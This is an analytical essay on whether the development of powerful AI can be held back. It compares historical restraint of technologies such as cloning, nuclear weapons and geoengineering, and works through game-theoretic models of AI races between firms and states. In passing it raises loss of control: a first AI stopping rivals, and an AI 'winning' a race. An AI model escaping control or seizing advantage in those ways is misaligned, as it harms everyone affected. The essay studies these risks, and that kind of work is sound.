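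For decades the main obstacle to solar geoengineering was a taboo among climate scientists. They published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote in favour of research. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Opposition then moved to outdoor tests. British researchers cancelled a trial that would have pumped water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, according to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*. A Harvard team spent from 2015 to 2024 trying to release a little chalk dust in the stratosphere. It cancelled a test flight over Sweden after resistance from Indigenous groups and environmentalists, and eventually abandoned the project, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped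 a test that sprayed sea salt to brighten clouds, after learning of it from the *New York Times*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* cites a tracker that lists 14 outdoor experiments for 2008 to 2028, only three of them completed.

Make Sunsets, a tiny Californian start-up that sells "cooling credits", broke ranks in 2022 by releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but ECOticias' *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico* (2026) reports that the Mexican government then moved to block such experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is more serious. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun*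 (2026), though La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* says it has so far tested its particles only in the laboratory.

Governments are also becoming more willing to support geoengineering research. The British research agency ARIA is funding five outdoor experiments, including one that tries to thicken Arctic sea ice with seawater. Total funding for solar geoengineering almost tripled in 2025, and most of the increase was public money, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere* by Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik about deliberately intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) attributes the change of mood to growing despair about limiting warming by other means. Nobody has yet deployed the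 technology at a scale that matters, but the restraint is visibly weakening as warming gets worse.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, and 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* in December 2024 thought it was at least a decade away. They recommended against building one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, they warned, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Several of the scientists had been working towards a mirror bacterium, and one of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala,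 gave up her research in the area.

Those scientists made a real sacrifice, but everybody else lost little. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror organism. Researchers still disagree about how far work towards such an organism should go, for instance whether to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. No one is known to have defied the warning. But it is only two years old, and the technology is still out of reach, so nobody has yet had to give up a mirror bacterium they could soon finish. So far, the case shows that scientists can agree early and quickly when the danger is extreme and the benefit modest.

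### Comparing the cases

Five features of a technology seem likely to affect whether restraint holds: how much private profit it offers, how much military advantage it gives, how visible the work is, how many actors could do it, and whether the harm falls on the builder. The table's entries are rough judgements, and people who know a case well might dispute some of them.

| Technology | Private profit | Military advantage | Visibility | Capable actors | Harm to the builder | Result so far |
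|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | None | Low | Many laboratories | Little; mostly to the child | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable editing | Small so far | None for decades | Low until a birth | Many laboratories | Little; mostly to the child | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Recombinant DNA | Very large | Some | Low | Few, then many | Laboratory staff first | Seven-month pause, then rules |
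| Nuclear weapons | Small | Very large | High | Dozens of states | Through retaliation | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Very low | Dozens of states | Possible, if disease spreads | Ban with a huge secret violation |
| Solar geoengineering | Small so far | Little | High at full scale | Large countries | Shared with everyone | No deployment; taboo weakening |
| Mirror life | Small | None obvious | Low | None yet | Yes, if the warning is right | Not built |

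The more private profit a technology offered, the less it tended to be held back. Recombinant DNA was the only technology in the table that offered investors very large profits, and scientists resumed work on it fastest. Cloning and heritable editing offered much less. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio failed before anyone needed to prosecute them, which would be unlikely in an industry that investors were extremely eager to enter.

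The most determined defectors were states seeking military advantage, although most states interested in nuclear weapons went without them. North Korea endured decades of isolation for its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an industrial-scale biological weapons programme. By contrast, He Jiankui, who created gene-edited babies, had no government willing to protect him and was imprisoned after one experiment.

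Visibility helps explain why the nuclear treaty has done better than the biological one. A plant for making bomb material is large and expensive and leaves physical traces that inspectors can look for, whereas a fermenter that makes anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. Visibility also helps protesters. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that outdoor tests the public could see met strong resistance, while similar work went ahead in less visible places. This is a reason to read the whole table with caution, because the best-hidden breaches would not appear in it.

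The number of actors able to develop a technology mattered less than one might expect. Many laboratories could attempt to clone a baby, but none has been shown to have succeeded. They all work in countries with medical licences, ethics boards and journalists, and AI Impacts argues that norms are strong when they back up enforceable rules. If Pfizer had defied regulators by deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19, it might have lost its standing in medicine altogether. A technology is still easier to hold back when few actors can develop it, and high costs help to keep that number small. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

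People have also held back technologies that would mainly harm someone other than the builder. If a doctor cloned a baby, the child would bear most of the physical risk. Doctors held back because they feared punishment and disgrace. With mirror life, the danger to the builder seems to have mattered, though the scientists who stopped may also have been worried about everyone else.

### Were these technologies less valuable, or only delayed?

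A sceptic can say that the successes on this list required little sacrifice. Nobody gave up trillions of dollars by not cloning people. Nixon gave up a weapon his advisers thought nearly useless. Grace herself wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons "just aren't useful". Geoengineering is the best counterexample because its estimated value is so large, but a country that paid for it would keep only a small share of the benefit. AI Impacts acknowledges this problem. It says the biggest reason to doubt that its three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is hard to know who could capture the value.

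This objection is mostly right about private profit. None of the seven cases shows companies permanently giving up a technology that would have made them rich. The objection is weaker on military value, because the bomb was plainly valuable to states such as South Korea and Taiwan, which are next to nuclear-armed adversaries. They stopped because the United States made the consequences of continuing outweigh that value. Allies, courts and customers can all lower a technology's value to its builder.

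The other objection is that these technologies have only been delayed. Start-ups are editing embryos in the laboratory, geoengineering is receiving public money, and recombinant DNA became an industry. Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won’t Stop Rich Donors from Trying* reports that donors said they still wanted to support the science after the tests in Sweden and Alameda were stopped. If the claim is that someone will *ever* build powerful AI, delays like these hardly count against it.

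Often, though, people wanted a delay. The scientists at Asilomar wanted time to write safety rules, and they got it. Some people said in 2018 that embryo editing was premature, and better tools have since arrived. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos it sometimes caused large unintended changes, even the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer form, can change a single letter. A developmental biologist told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing human embryos was a non-starter, and that the new work made it a possibility again. The ban didn't stop this progress, because it applied to making babies and left much of the laboratory research legal. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all, which she considers a bad mental habit.

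A delay is much less useful if nobody can learn during it. AI Impacts finds that large countries won't attempt geoengineering until outdoor experiments have measured its risks, but campaigners have blocked those experiments, partly by arguing that the risks are unknown. Twenty years after Crutzen's article, a government that suddenly wanted to cool the planet would have little more than computer models and laboratory results to rely on. People who want to hold back powerful AI until it is safe would need rules more like those for embryo editing, which separate research that makes the technology safer from the act the rules are meant to prevent. That may be harder for AI, because some safety experiments require a highly capable system.

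### Where powerful AI fits

Powerful AI has the two features that made other technologies hardest to hold back. Developers expect to make a great deal of money from it, and governments expect military advantage. AI Impacts thinks developers will capture its value more easily than a builder of nuclear power stations or a country that cools the planet. No technology in the table combines very large private profit with very large military advantage. Recombinant DNA promised large profits, and scientists resumed work on it within a year. Nine states have nuclear weapons because of their military value. If powerful AI offers both, companies and generals will press governments to allow it.

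AI is also further along than most of these technologies were when people held them back. The taboo on geoengineering lasted while the field had only a handful of papers, and the warning about mirror life came a decade or more before anyone could build it. AI Impacts doubts that such a taboo could work on a field with a large body of research and many people whose careers depend on it.

Other features are more encouraging. Few actors can train a frontier model, which for now makes AI more like the bomb than like embryo editing. The largest training runs also need huge data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. AI facilities could therefore be as visible as those used to build the bomb, while their purpose is as ambiguous as that of a Soviet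 vaccine factory. How much of that ambiguity inspectors could remove depends on the schemes that people have proposed for AI.

The risk of harm to themselves will deter developers only if they believe in it. If they came to believe that powerful AI would probably kill them along with everyone else, as biologists believe of mirror bacteria, they would see no profit or military advantage in building it, and it would be worthless to them, like the machines Grace describes. There might then be no true race, as she argues elsewhere in her essay. But the biologists agreed quickly on the danger and had only modest benefits to give up. AI developers disagree about the danger, and some of them see powerful AI as the largest opportunity in the history of business.

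## When does self-interest favour racing, and when restraint?

Many AI developers both want powerful AI and fear it. Whether such a developer goes ahead depends on how it weighs the prize against the danger, and on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers have built simple models of this choice in which each side decides once, without knowing what the other has decided. These one-shot models ignore how rivals react to each other over time, but they make it easy to see that changing a single assumption can turn a situation in which both sides should race into one in which both should hold back.

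### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) proposed the model that later authors usually start from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which will be extremely powerful. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

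The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. The losers' safety levels make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where *e* stands for enmity. When enmity is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe.

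The maximum capability, μ, determines how much recklessness helps a team. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point seldom decides the race, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it can make up for any gap in capability.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth at the time, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety, *s*, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the team gets *s* on average if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if an equally careful rival does, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety only makes a catastrophe more likely, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop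 cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 80 per cent. Two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 take every precaution.

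Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Their formulas give these chances of catastrophe when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
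| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win if it is careful, so it takes risks. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from a close contest. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent.

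Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill (μ) set at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

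In this model, a team that considers catastrophe much worse than defeat has low enmity. Suppose a team rates success at 1, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −9. If we rescale these so that catastrophe is 0 and success is 1, defeat becomes 0.9 and the team's enmity is 0.1. With μ at 1, even five such teams would take every precaution if none knew its own capability. The frightening results therefore come from teams that hate losing nearly as much as they fear ruin, or that can go much faster by being careless.

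However, no team in the model can decline to build. Even a team that chooses complete safety is still trying to win, and one team always wins. The model can explain why competitors might build powerful AI without adequate safety, but it assumes that someone builds it.

### Two states that can pause

An illustrative example adds the option of pausing, which means going slowly enough to be sure that the system is safe. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely. If only one races, it finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Each racer's system has a 15 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other's. If either fails, each state loses *C*, whichever was ahead.

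One state's average payoffs are:

- If both pause, it gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- If it races alone, it gets 0.85 × 1 − 0.15*C*.
- If it pauses alone, it gets 0.85 × 0 − 0.15*C*, or −0.15*C*.
- If both race, the chance that neither system fails is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which leaves a 0.2775 chance of catastrophe. It gets 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775*C*, or about 0.361 − 0.2775*C*.

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better if 0.85 − 0.15*C* > 0.5, which holds when *C* is below 2.33. Against a rival that races, racing is better if 0.361 − 0.2775*C* > −0.15*C*, which holds when *C* is below 2.83.

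| One state's payoff | *C* = 2 | *C* = 2.5 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Both race | −0.19 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| It pauses alone | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.45 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Pausing always pays |

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 2.33 and in a coordination game when it is between 2.33 and 2.83. Above 2.83, racing makes a state worse off even if its rival is racing, because the danger added by a second racer outweighs the value of its chance of winning.

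In the coordination game, the trust a state needs falls quickly as *C* rises. At a *C* of 2.4, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 85 per cent likely to pause too, but at 2.7 a likelihood of 24 per cent is enough. Persuading governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought therefore makes a pause easier to arrange, because it can take them out of the prisoner's dilemma and also reduces the assurance they need from each other.

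A mutual pause in this example delays powerful AI and makes it safe, but one of the states still builds it. The same numbers would describe a permanent halt only if each state valued a world without powerful AI at 0.5, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss. A government eager for new medicines and economic growth might value that world at only 0.3. It would then race against a pausing rival whenever *C* is below 3.67. If *C* is between 2.83 and 3.67, two such governments would each want to race only if the other didn't. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain than an agreement to stop for good.

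### If only the winner's system can fail

If *C* is above 2.83, a state that sees its rival racing should still pause, but this assumes that a losing racer's system can cause a catastrophe too. Suppose instead that only the winner's system can, perhaps because the first powerful AI prevents anyone from building another. The chance of catastrophe is then 15 per cent whether one state races or both do. If both race, each gets 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15*C*, or 0.425 − 0.15*C*. A state that pauses while the other races gets −0.15*C*, so it would do better by 0.425 if it raced too, however large *C* is.

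A state in this position expects the same danger whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. The best reply to a pausing rival hasn't changed, because there was only one racer in that case anyway. So above 2.33, the states are in a coordination game at any *C*, and fear alone will never make one of them pause while the other races.

The arithmetic is the same if both systems can fail but always fail together. This is plausible, since competing developers use similar methods and could overlook the same flaw. Real systems would probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, which would put the point at which pausing is always in a developer's interest above 2.83.

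### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who say that AI development can't be stopped often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, or as something with the same structure. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months could become permanent. He expected any arms control agreement to be unstable. Hunter Ash argued that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can own bombs without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. He added that a country that held back could not retaliate once its rival had succeeded, and concluded that holding back makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50 per cent.

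The post's author, who teaches philosophy, replies with a model very close to the example in which only the winner's system can fail. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. Winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and doom is worth −*D*. If *q* is the chance of doom, racing against a rival that has stopped is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Ash's 50 per cent is right if *D* equals *W*. If *D* is nine times *W*, a 10 per cent chance of doom is enough to make it a coordination game, and if *D* is 99 times *W*, 1 per cent is enough.

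This answers Ash's figure well, though not his worry about a rival that builds in secret. In the model, a builder holds back because of its own risk of failing, so restraint doesn't depend on retaliation. But if a rival races, racing is still the best reply unless doom is certain. The author accepts this and says the hard part of an agreement would be verification and assurance.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar conclusion with different assumptions in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x* of coming first, where *x* is less than a half.

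A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than the cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a coordination game. For example, if coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 3, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if *c* is below 3. Once one country accelerates, the other bears the cost whether or not it accelerates, so it should accelerate too.

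Despite its title, the RAND report does not find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post's author acknowledges that it can be one if the chance of doom is low enough. More importantly, in both analyses a government that is convinced its rival will race should race too, whichever game they are in. The difference between the games therefore matters only if something can change that conviction.

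### Four worlds and a 15 per cent guess

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate model of the choice between pausing and racing, applied to superintelligence. The model includes the gap in capability between the leading state and the laggard; the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1; the cost of losing control, *C*; and technological uncertainty, σ. If control is kept, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*. A state that pauses is completely safe but slower, and a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins.

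They sort the possible situations into worlds according to each state's best replies. In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause because a catastrophe would be too damaging. In *Trust*, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice. In *Preemption*, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has a chance to catch up.

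For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds:

| Assumptions | *C* above which pausing is the best reply to pausing | *C* above which pausing is the best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

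Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can fail, yet above some level of *C* their states pause even against a racing rival, because the pausing state might still win. With the assumptions in the top row, it has about an 18 per cent chance of winning with a safe system, which prevents its reckless rival from causing a catastrophe. It had no such chance in the simpler two-state example. How much a careful state can do by continuing to compete therefore matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it.

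Subversion is the most worrying of the four worlds for anyone hoping that the leaders will stop. If the leading state has an advantage of 0.2, the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and *C* is 3, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it would hold back only if *C* were above about 3.6. So even a sensible pause by the leader can leave the work to a state that is more willing to take risks.

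The paper warrants caution because it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. It also describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one of the two states always wins. In practice, σ makes the winner depend more on chance, so a state gains less by speeding up. A state that doubted whether anyone could build superintelligence might behave differently.

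Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent figure as a reasonable value between survey estimates. Median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 per cent. Respondents were estimating how AI in general would turn out, rather than how much more dangerous one state's system would be if it raced. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing carries no risk.

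They also argue that governments' perception of *C* is rising, citing polls, open letters, safety summits and new government institutes. This evidence is consistent with more concern, but we can't tell from it whether any government has crossed the threshold. They accept that competition still dominates.

### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

Those who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

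One danger of racing is war. If a rival's project will soon make a state's nuclear deterrent worthless, attacking the rival's data centres may look safer than waiting. Rivals might not attack if they didn't understand what was being built, but then there would be no race to win. A state could try to hide its project, but it's hard to hide something that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or rivals might hold back because they thought they could win themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Rivals could also erase the lead by using spies to steal the system, and they would have more reason to use force if they couldn't.

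A system able to defeat any army could also kill its own makers if they lost control of it. AI would have to improve very suddenly for one state to gain a decisive advantage before others caught up, and researchers would then have the least time to work out how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and they might use it to stage a coup, even in a country that had raced to protect democracy.

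Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a coordination game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. The worse a race would be for everyone, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back, so they argue that imperfect verification could be enough for restraint.

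The argument works best against someone who firmly holds both assumptions, such as a strategist who expects superintelligence to bring total military dominance. It is weaker against a company that mainly expects profits, or a government that expects a useful but limited military lead. It also assumes that states care more about survival than dominance. A government that wanted to rule the world would put the payoff from racing alone against a trusting rival far above 2.

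An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 per cent chance, so the United States builds. Katzke and Futerman propose reducing the 20 per cent. An agreement wouldn't have to make a Chinese project impossible, but it would have to convince the United States that the chance of one was below 10 per cent.

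### How much would the winner win?

All these calculations favour restraint more if coming first is worth less. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the *C* at which two equal states can sustain a mutual pause. People who favour racing usually assume a very large advantage, called a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination.

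Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first developer of AGI would gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking. They point out that an advanced system might easily dominate a world with today's AI, yet give little advantage over a rival whose system was only slightly worse. If AI improves in small steps, a state might need to reach level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15.

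Such a lead would be hard to keep. Each improvement may require a disproportionate increase in computing power and data, so catching up could be easier than moving ahead. Competitors can also train their models on a better model's answers or steal its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, where level 5 would keep out the most capable states. A state that was about to lose for good might resort to sabotage or missiles. Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons as well as clever software, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

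Mateusz, writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, adds that a country can be much more powerful than its enemy and still be unable to impose its will. The United States had far greater resources than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to get the governments it wanted. But it limited what it would sacrifice and how much harm it would inflict in those wars, and a country that could disable its rival's nuclear weapons would be in a much stronger position.

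The best argument for a large advantage is still that powerful AI could improve itself, turning a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible if the improvements don't run into diminishing returns too soon, and they call it a key uncertainty. Whether it would happen is probably the most important factual question in the dispute, because such a feedback loop would make winning more valuable and leave less time for safety.

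If the winner's advantage turns out to be small, that would favour restraint in two ways. A state would lose little by coming second, so it would have less reason to race. Several developers would also go on to run powerful systems of their own, any of which might fail and cause a catastrophe. That makes the assumption of independent failures more realistic and gives each state more reason to avoid adding another system.

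But a small winner's advantage would not remove the reason to build. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, two states always pause when there is no winner's advantage, because each gets the full benefit whoever wins and loses nothing by waiting. Real governments and companies would lose something by waiting, because profits and cures would come later. Powerful AI could also become an industry without letting anyone dominate the world, as recombinant DNA did.

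### Racing without a race

The most basic objection to talk of an AI race is that people can race even when it is against their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for draughts. Their playing chess doesn't make the event a chess tournament, just as companies' hurrying to build AI doesn't prove that hurrying serves them best. Grace also imagines several cities, each dragging a huge wooden horse through the gates before its enemies can get one. The horses may contain treasure or soldiers, and a city can't tell which from the fact that its neighbours want one.

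The distinction matters because people use the race as an excuse for going fast. If going fast is each developer's best choice, that might justify imposing risks on others, and asking rivals to slow down would be pointless. If developers are mistaken about this, pointing out the mistake could be enough to stop some of them. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace noted that one side can come out ahead in an ordinary arms race, but in an AI race the AI may win instead of any of the competitors.

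Grace's point is strongest where *C* is high enough that racing is an error whatever the rival does. But in a coordination game, two states that race may be making no error, given what each expects of the other. She describes a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person sprints because he thinks Bob might, and trusts himself to do it more carefully. Whether he is wrong to run depends on how likely Bob is to run and how much a second runner weakens the ice.

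Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum face the same difficulty. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual racing is worth 2 to each side, then lower that to 1 to account for the dangers. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and holding back alone 0, so each side should still race whatever the other does. They are unsure whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will. Their case against racing therefore depends largely on whether a state can influence its opponent, through cooperation or deterrence, before the opponent decides.

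Grace also wrote in Time that what is good for one player may not be good for society. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved may care a lot. Racing could be in their interest, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

### What the leaders believe

A defender of the inevitability claim can accept all the arithmetic and argue that leaders will put different numbers into it, since a government acts on its leaders' own estimates of *C* and the chance of failure. In the two-state example with independent failures, racing is the best reply to a pausing rival when *C* is below (0.5 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the chance of failure. This threshold is 2.33 when *q* is 15 per cent, 9 when it is 5 per cent, and 49 when it is 1 per cent. A leader who thinks the experts are exaggerating, and puts the chance at 1 per cent,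 could regard a catastrophe as twenty times as bad as victory is good and still race.

One such leader is enough for the AI to be built. Suppose both governments put *C* at 5, but one thinks the chance of failure is 15 per cent and the other 2 per cent. The worried government pauses whatever the other does. The confident one would race at any *C* below 24, so it builds alone.

Leaders may also believe in the danger but discount it because it is distant. If victory comes now and disaster ten years later, a leader who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year treats a *C* of 5 as about 1.9, which is low enough to race. Some people might even accept the danger for personal reasons. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* observed that building a superintelligence quickly could make the difference, for an individual, between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely.

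Some leaders may prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case, which they call enmity above 1, but leave it out of their analysis. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The scientists went ahead with the test only after calculating that the chance of this disaster was tiny.

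If a leader regards defeat as exactly as bad as ruin, the choice between racing and pausing depends heavily on what happens after a pause. In the two-state example, a mutual pause leaves the contest open, so each side still has an even chance of eventual defeat. Such a leader should race at any *C*, even against a rival that is pausing. If the pause ended the contest and left both states where they are, at a value of 0.5 each, the same leader would prefer it whenever *C* was above 2.33. An agreement that only postpones the race would therefore not reassure the leaders who most fear losing it.

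Leaders' beliefs are hard to infer from the fact that they race. According to the same post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. If failures are independent, someone who accepts that figure and races against other racers must put *C* below 4.5. But if only the winner's system can fail, the same behaviour is consistent with any *C*, so the racers could be people who think the prize is worth the danger or people who would gladly stop if they were sure the others would.

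## Can rivals slow down together over time?

If two developers would each stop if the other did, each needs a way to find out whether the other has stopped. They have no way to do this in one-shot models, where each chooses only once, but real developers can study each other's products and change course at any time. One can slow down on condition that its rival does too, and speed up again if the rival cheats, so the prospect of a renewed race might keep both slow. Whether it does depends mostly on how dangerous the race is and how much a developer can gain by cheating before anyone notices.

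### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so pausing freezes its capability, and it can start again at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe could strike at a yearly rate called the hazard, ending both firms' profits for good. As the leader moves further above the threshold, the hazard stays the same or rises.

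In this model, a firm that develops at full speed makes its own profit grow at a rate α and its rival's shrink at a smaller rate β. The firms can race forever, or they can pace, which means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. Firms that pace advance together at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below this difference, both prefer racing together to pacing together. Whatever its rival does, either firm can get at least the payoff from racing together by racing itself, so they can't pace permanently.

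When the hazard is above a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not. If a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down drops from full speed to *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Above the cutoff, the leader therefore gains by slowing down even though its rival won't. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms are in a coordination game.

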